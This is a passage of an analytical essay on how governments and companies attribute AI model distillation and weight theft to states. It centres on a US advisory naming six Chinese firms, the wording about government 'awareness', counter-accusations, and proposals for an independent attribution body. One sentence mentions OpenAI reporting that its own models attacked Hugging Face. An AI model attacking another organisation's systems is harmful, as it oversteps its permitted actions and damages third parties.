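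Kratsios accused Moonshot of distilling Fable 5, one of Anthropic's most capable models. CyberScoop's *Feds accuse China of 'systematic' distillation of U.S. AI models* dates the accusation to June, and Defense One's *China is trying to steal US AI models' secrets, intel agencies warn* to July.

The most formal accusation came on 8 September, 197 days after Anthropic's. It was a joint advisory with the number AA26-251A, according to WaterISAC (2026), which shares security information among water utilities. The advisory itself, NSA, CISA and FBI's *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026), named six companies:

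| Company | When | American models it used |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | From late 2024 or earlier | Claude, Gemini, GPT and Grok |
| Moonshot AI | From mid-2025 or earlier | Claude, Gemini, GPT and Grok |
| Alibaba | Late 2025 | Claude and GPT |
| MiniMax | Late 2025 | Claude and Gemini |
| StepFun | Late 2025 to early 2026 | Claude and GPT |
| Z.AI | By mid-2026 | Claude and GPT |

The agencies wrote that distillation was the core of these companies' development strategy. They said DeepSeek's published training cost of $5.6 million was misleading because it left out the true cost of the data the company had extracted. Most of their recommendations were about defence and cooperation, such as watching for new accounts that immediately reach their usage limits and sharing intelligence between developers and cloud companies.

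The agencies advised developers to subtly alter their models' answers when they suspected distillation. The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* objects that wrongly suspected customers would get worse answers and have no way to know.

The details also let outsiders find a mistake. The agencies wrote that between late 2024 and mid-2025 DeepSeek distilled several models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, to train R1 and V3. But OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, and Anthropic released Sonnet 4.5 that September. DeepSeek had released R1 in January 2025, before any of the Claude models they listed came out. At least some of the dates, models or purposes must be wrong, though this does not show that DeepSeek is innocent. The agencies may have combined several campaigns, or meant later versions of V3.

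### "Likely with Chinese government awareness"

The agencies chose their words about China's government carefully. In the summary, they wrote that the six companies had extracted the data "likely with Chinese government awareness". In the section on attribution, they wrote that China's AI sector had turned to distillation "likely with the knowledge of the Chinese government". The second statement is about an industry's strategy, which a government could know about without knowing of any particular campaign.

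If "likely" has its official meaning, the agencies think there is a 55 to 80% chance that the government knew about the campaign. A government that directs a campaign must also know about it, so on the agencies' figures, the chance that the government directed this one could be anywhere from almost zero to 80%.

"Awareness" is also a very weak claim unless it comes with a date and the name of an office. Any official in Beijing could read Anthropic's accusation online after 23 February, so the claim is informative only if it means that officials knew earlier or knew more than the press did. Awareness alone doesn't meet the "state-ignored" grade on Healey's scale, which also requires that the government decline to act.

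News reports interpreted the phrase differently. The Next Web read it as "awareness, not direction", while CyberScoop described the practice as "tacitly encouraged but not directed" by China's leaders. Encouragement is a stronger claim than awareness. In their two sentences, the agencies neither say that China's leaders directed the practice nor rule it out.

Liu Chang, a spokesman for the Chinese embassy, dismissed the advisory as a deliberate attack on China's development of AI, The Next Web reported, citing Bloomberg. None of the six companies answered requests for comment. Their silence is not much evidence of guilt, because a company that says nothing avoids a denial that someone could later disprove.

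American developers are also open to a charge of hypocrisy. CyberScoop notes that artists, authors and publishers are suing them for training on copyrighted work without permission. The charge does not make the accusations false, but it makes them less effective at setting a norm. It would have less force after a theft of weights, because training on published books does not involve breaking into anyone's network.

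### Summits, trade and the accuser's own interests

The memorandum came a month before President Trump was due to visit Beijing, and Axios warned that it could complicate the trip. Officials sometimes accuse a state publicly even when a summit is approaching. Egloff and Smeets describe how the United States published its charges against five Chinese officers in May 2014, while the two governments were preparing a presidential summit. Publishing the charges moved cybersecurity up the agenda.

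Trade talks create similar pressures. According to Just Security, the United States had suspended a rule extending export restrictions to the subsidiaries of listed companies until November 2026, as part of a truce with China. China could answer new sanctions by restricting exports of rare earths, which American industry cannot easily replace. This gives officials a reason to prefer a mild word. Outsiders cannot tell whether the agencies wrote "awareness" because their evidence supported nothing stronger or because a stronger word would have endangered the truce.

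Intelligence agencies may want to keep quiet about which state was responsible, either to protect a source or because another agency is still watching the group. But Egloff and Smeets note that agencies also compete for money, and a famous success can help justify a budget.

A company whose weights are stolen has an obvious reason to blame a state, because customers and investors may forgive it for losing to a foreign intelligence service but not to an amateur. In September 2016 the internet company Yahoo announced that a "state-sponsored actor" had stolen data from at least 500 million accounts. Yahoo had a similar reason to blame a state, since it had agreed two months earlier to sell its main business and the deal was not yet complete. It gave no evidence, and a security firm soon said that the thieves were ordinary criminals. In March 2017 American prosecutors charged two Russian intelligence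 officers and two criminal hackers whom the officers had allegedly hired or protected. If those charges are accurate, Yahoo's claim was largely right, although its interest in blaming a state had been a good reason to doubt it.

Readers can allow for a company's motive without ignoring its evidence. They can ask whether the company would have published the same finding if the culprit had been embarrassing to it. OpenAI did publish such a finding when it announced that its own models had attacked Hugging Face. A developer could also let an outside firm examine its logs before it names anyone, and promise in advance to publish the firm's conclusion.

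### Counter-accusations

An accused state can also make accusations of its own. RUSI's *The Challenge of Non-Western Cyber Attribution* lists China, Iran, Venezuela and Ethiopia among the countries that now do so, and warns that competing accounts may undermine trust in efforts to promote responsible behaviour.

In May 2023 Microsoft, the United States and its closest intelligence allies described Volt Typhoon as a Chinese state group that had broken into American infrastructure, including on Guam. In 2024 China's National Computer Virus Emergency Response Center published three reports that called the group an American invention. In the first, the centre linked the group to a criminal ransomware gang, partly by citing research from Western security companies, which replied that the centre had misread their work. In the third, it cited a leaked CIA tool that could insert foreign-language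 text into malware, and argued that the United States plants false clues to make other countries look responsible for its attacks.

The tool was real, but its existence does not show that anyone used it in this case. The *Wall Street Journal* reported in April 2025 that, despite China's public denials, Chinese officials had privately linked the intrusions to American support for Taiwan at a meeting in Geneva in December 2024, which the Americans present took as an indirect admission. A public denial is weak evidence of innocence, since a guilty government also has good reason to issue one.

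In October 2025 China's Ministry of State Security accused the NSA of attacking the National Time Service Center, which keeps China's standard time, for more than two years. According to the ministry, the NSA exploited a flaw in a foreign brand of mobile phone to steal data from the centre's staff in 2022, then used stolen passwords to get into the centre's computers, and later deployed 42 hacking tools. The American embassy neither confirmed nor denied the accusation, and replied that China was the most active cyber threat to the United States.

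China's accusation against the NSA is plausible, since the agency certainly conducts such operations, but outsiders cannot confirm it from what China published. They often cannot confirm American accusations either. If the United States names a state over stolen weights and keeps its evidence secret, it will have little ground to complain when that state accuses the NSA and keeps its own evidence secret. Third countries would then probably side with whichever government they already trusted.

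### Proposals for an independent body

One proposed remedy is to let somebody other than a government make the finding. *Stateless Attribution*, a RAND study (Davis, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2017), proposed a Global Cyber Attribution Consortium of 20 to 40 experts from technology companies, universities and research organisations around the world. A team of usually fewer than ten would investigate a major attack at the victim's request, and other members would look for flaws in its conclusions. The consortium would publish its evidence and its level of confidence, and leave punishment to others.

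Davis and colleagues would exclude states from the consortium for three reasons: states often will not publish their evidence, they make accusations for political ends, and they would steer the consortium away from cases that might expose their own operations. The Internet Governance Project (2017) supported this independence from states. Microsoft, which paid for Davis and colleagues' study, had earlier called for an intergovernmental body modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency, according to CyberScoop's *International nonprofit would ease work of cyber-attribution*.

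The main objection to such a consortium is that it would have no secret intelligence. Davis and colleagues reply that private investigators have often attributed attacks without it, and cite APT1, the attack on Sony, and the 2016 theft of emails from the Democratic National Committee. Where intelligence is essential, the consortium could say so, or a state could volunteer what it knows.

The examples that Davis and colleagues give do not fully answer the objection. They report that the private coalition that investigated the Sony attack stopped short of blaming a state. Mandiant did blame one in the APT1 case, but its critics doubted the link to the state. The cases show that outsiders can identify a hacking group, but not that they can prove who gives it orders. Evidence volunteered by a state may also mislead, because the state can share intercepts that support its view and withhold those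 that don't.

To investigate a weight theft, the consortium would need the developer's cooperation, but the consortium's possible members included Microsoft and Huawei, which both build AI models. A developer would be unlikely to open its logs to a competitor, so the consortium would need investigators with no stake in the industry, or strict rules about who could see what.

If the consortium reported that it could not identify the culprit, the accused state would probably present this as an acquittal, even if the experts had lacked only the decisive intercept. The consortium could reduce that risk by publishing separate findings on the machine, the group and the government, each with its own level of confidence. A developer could then show that independent experts had confirmed who broke in, even if they had not established who gave the order.
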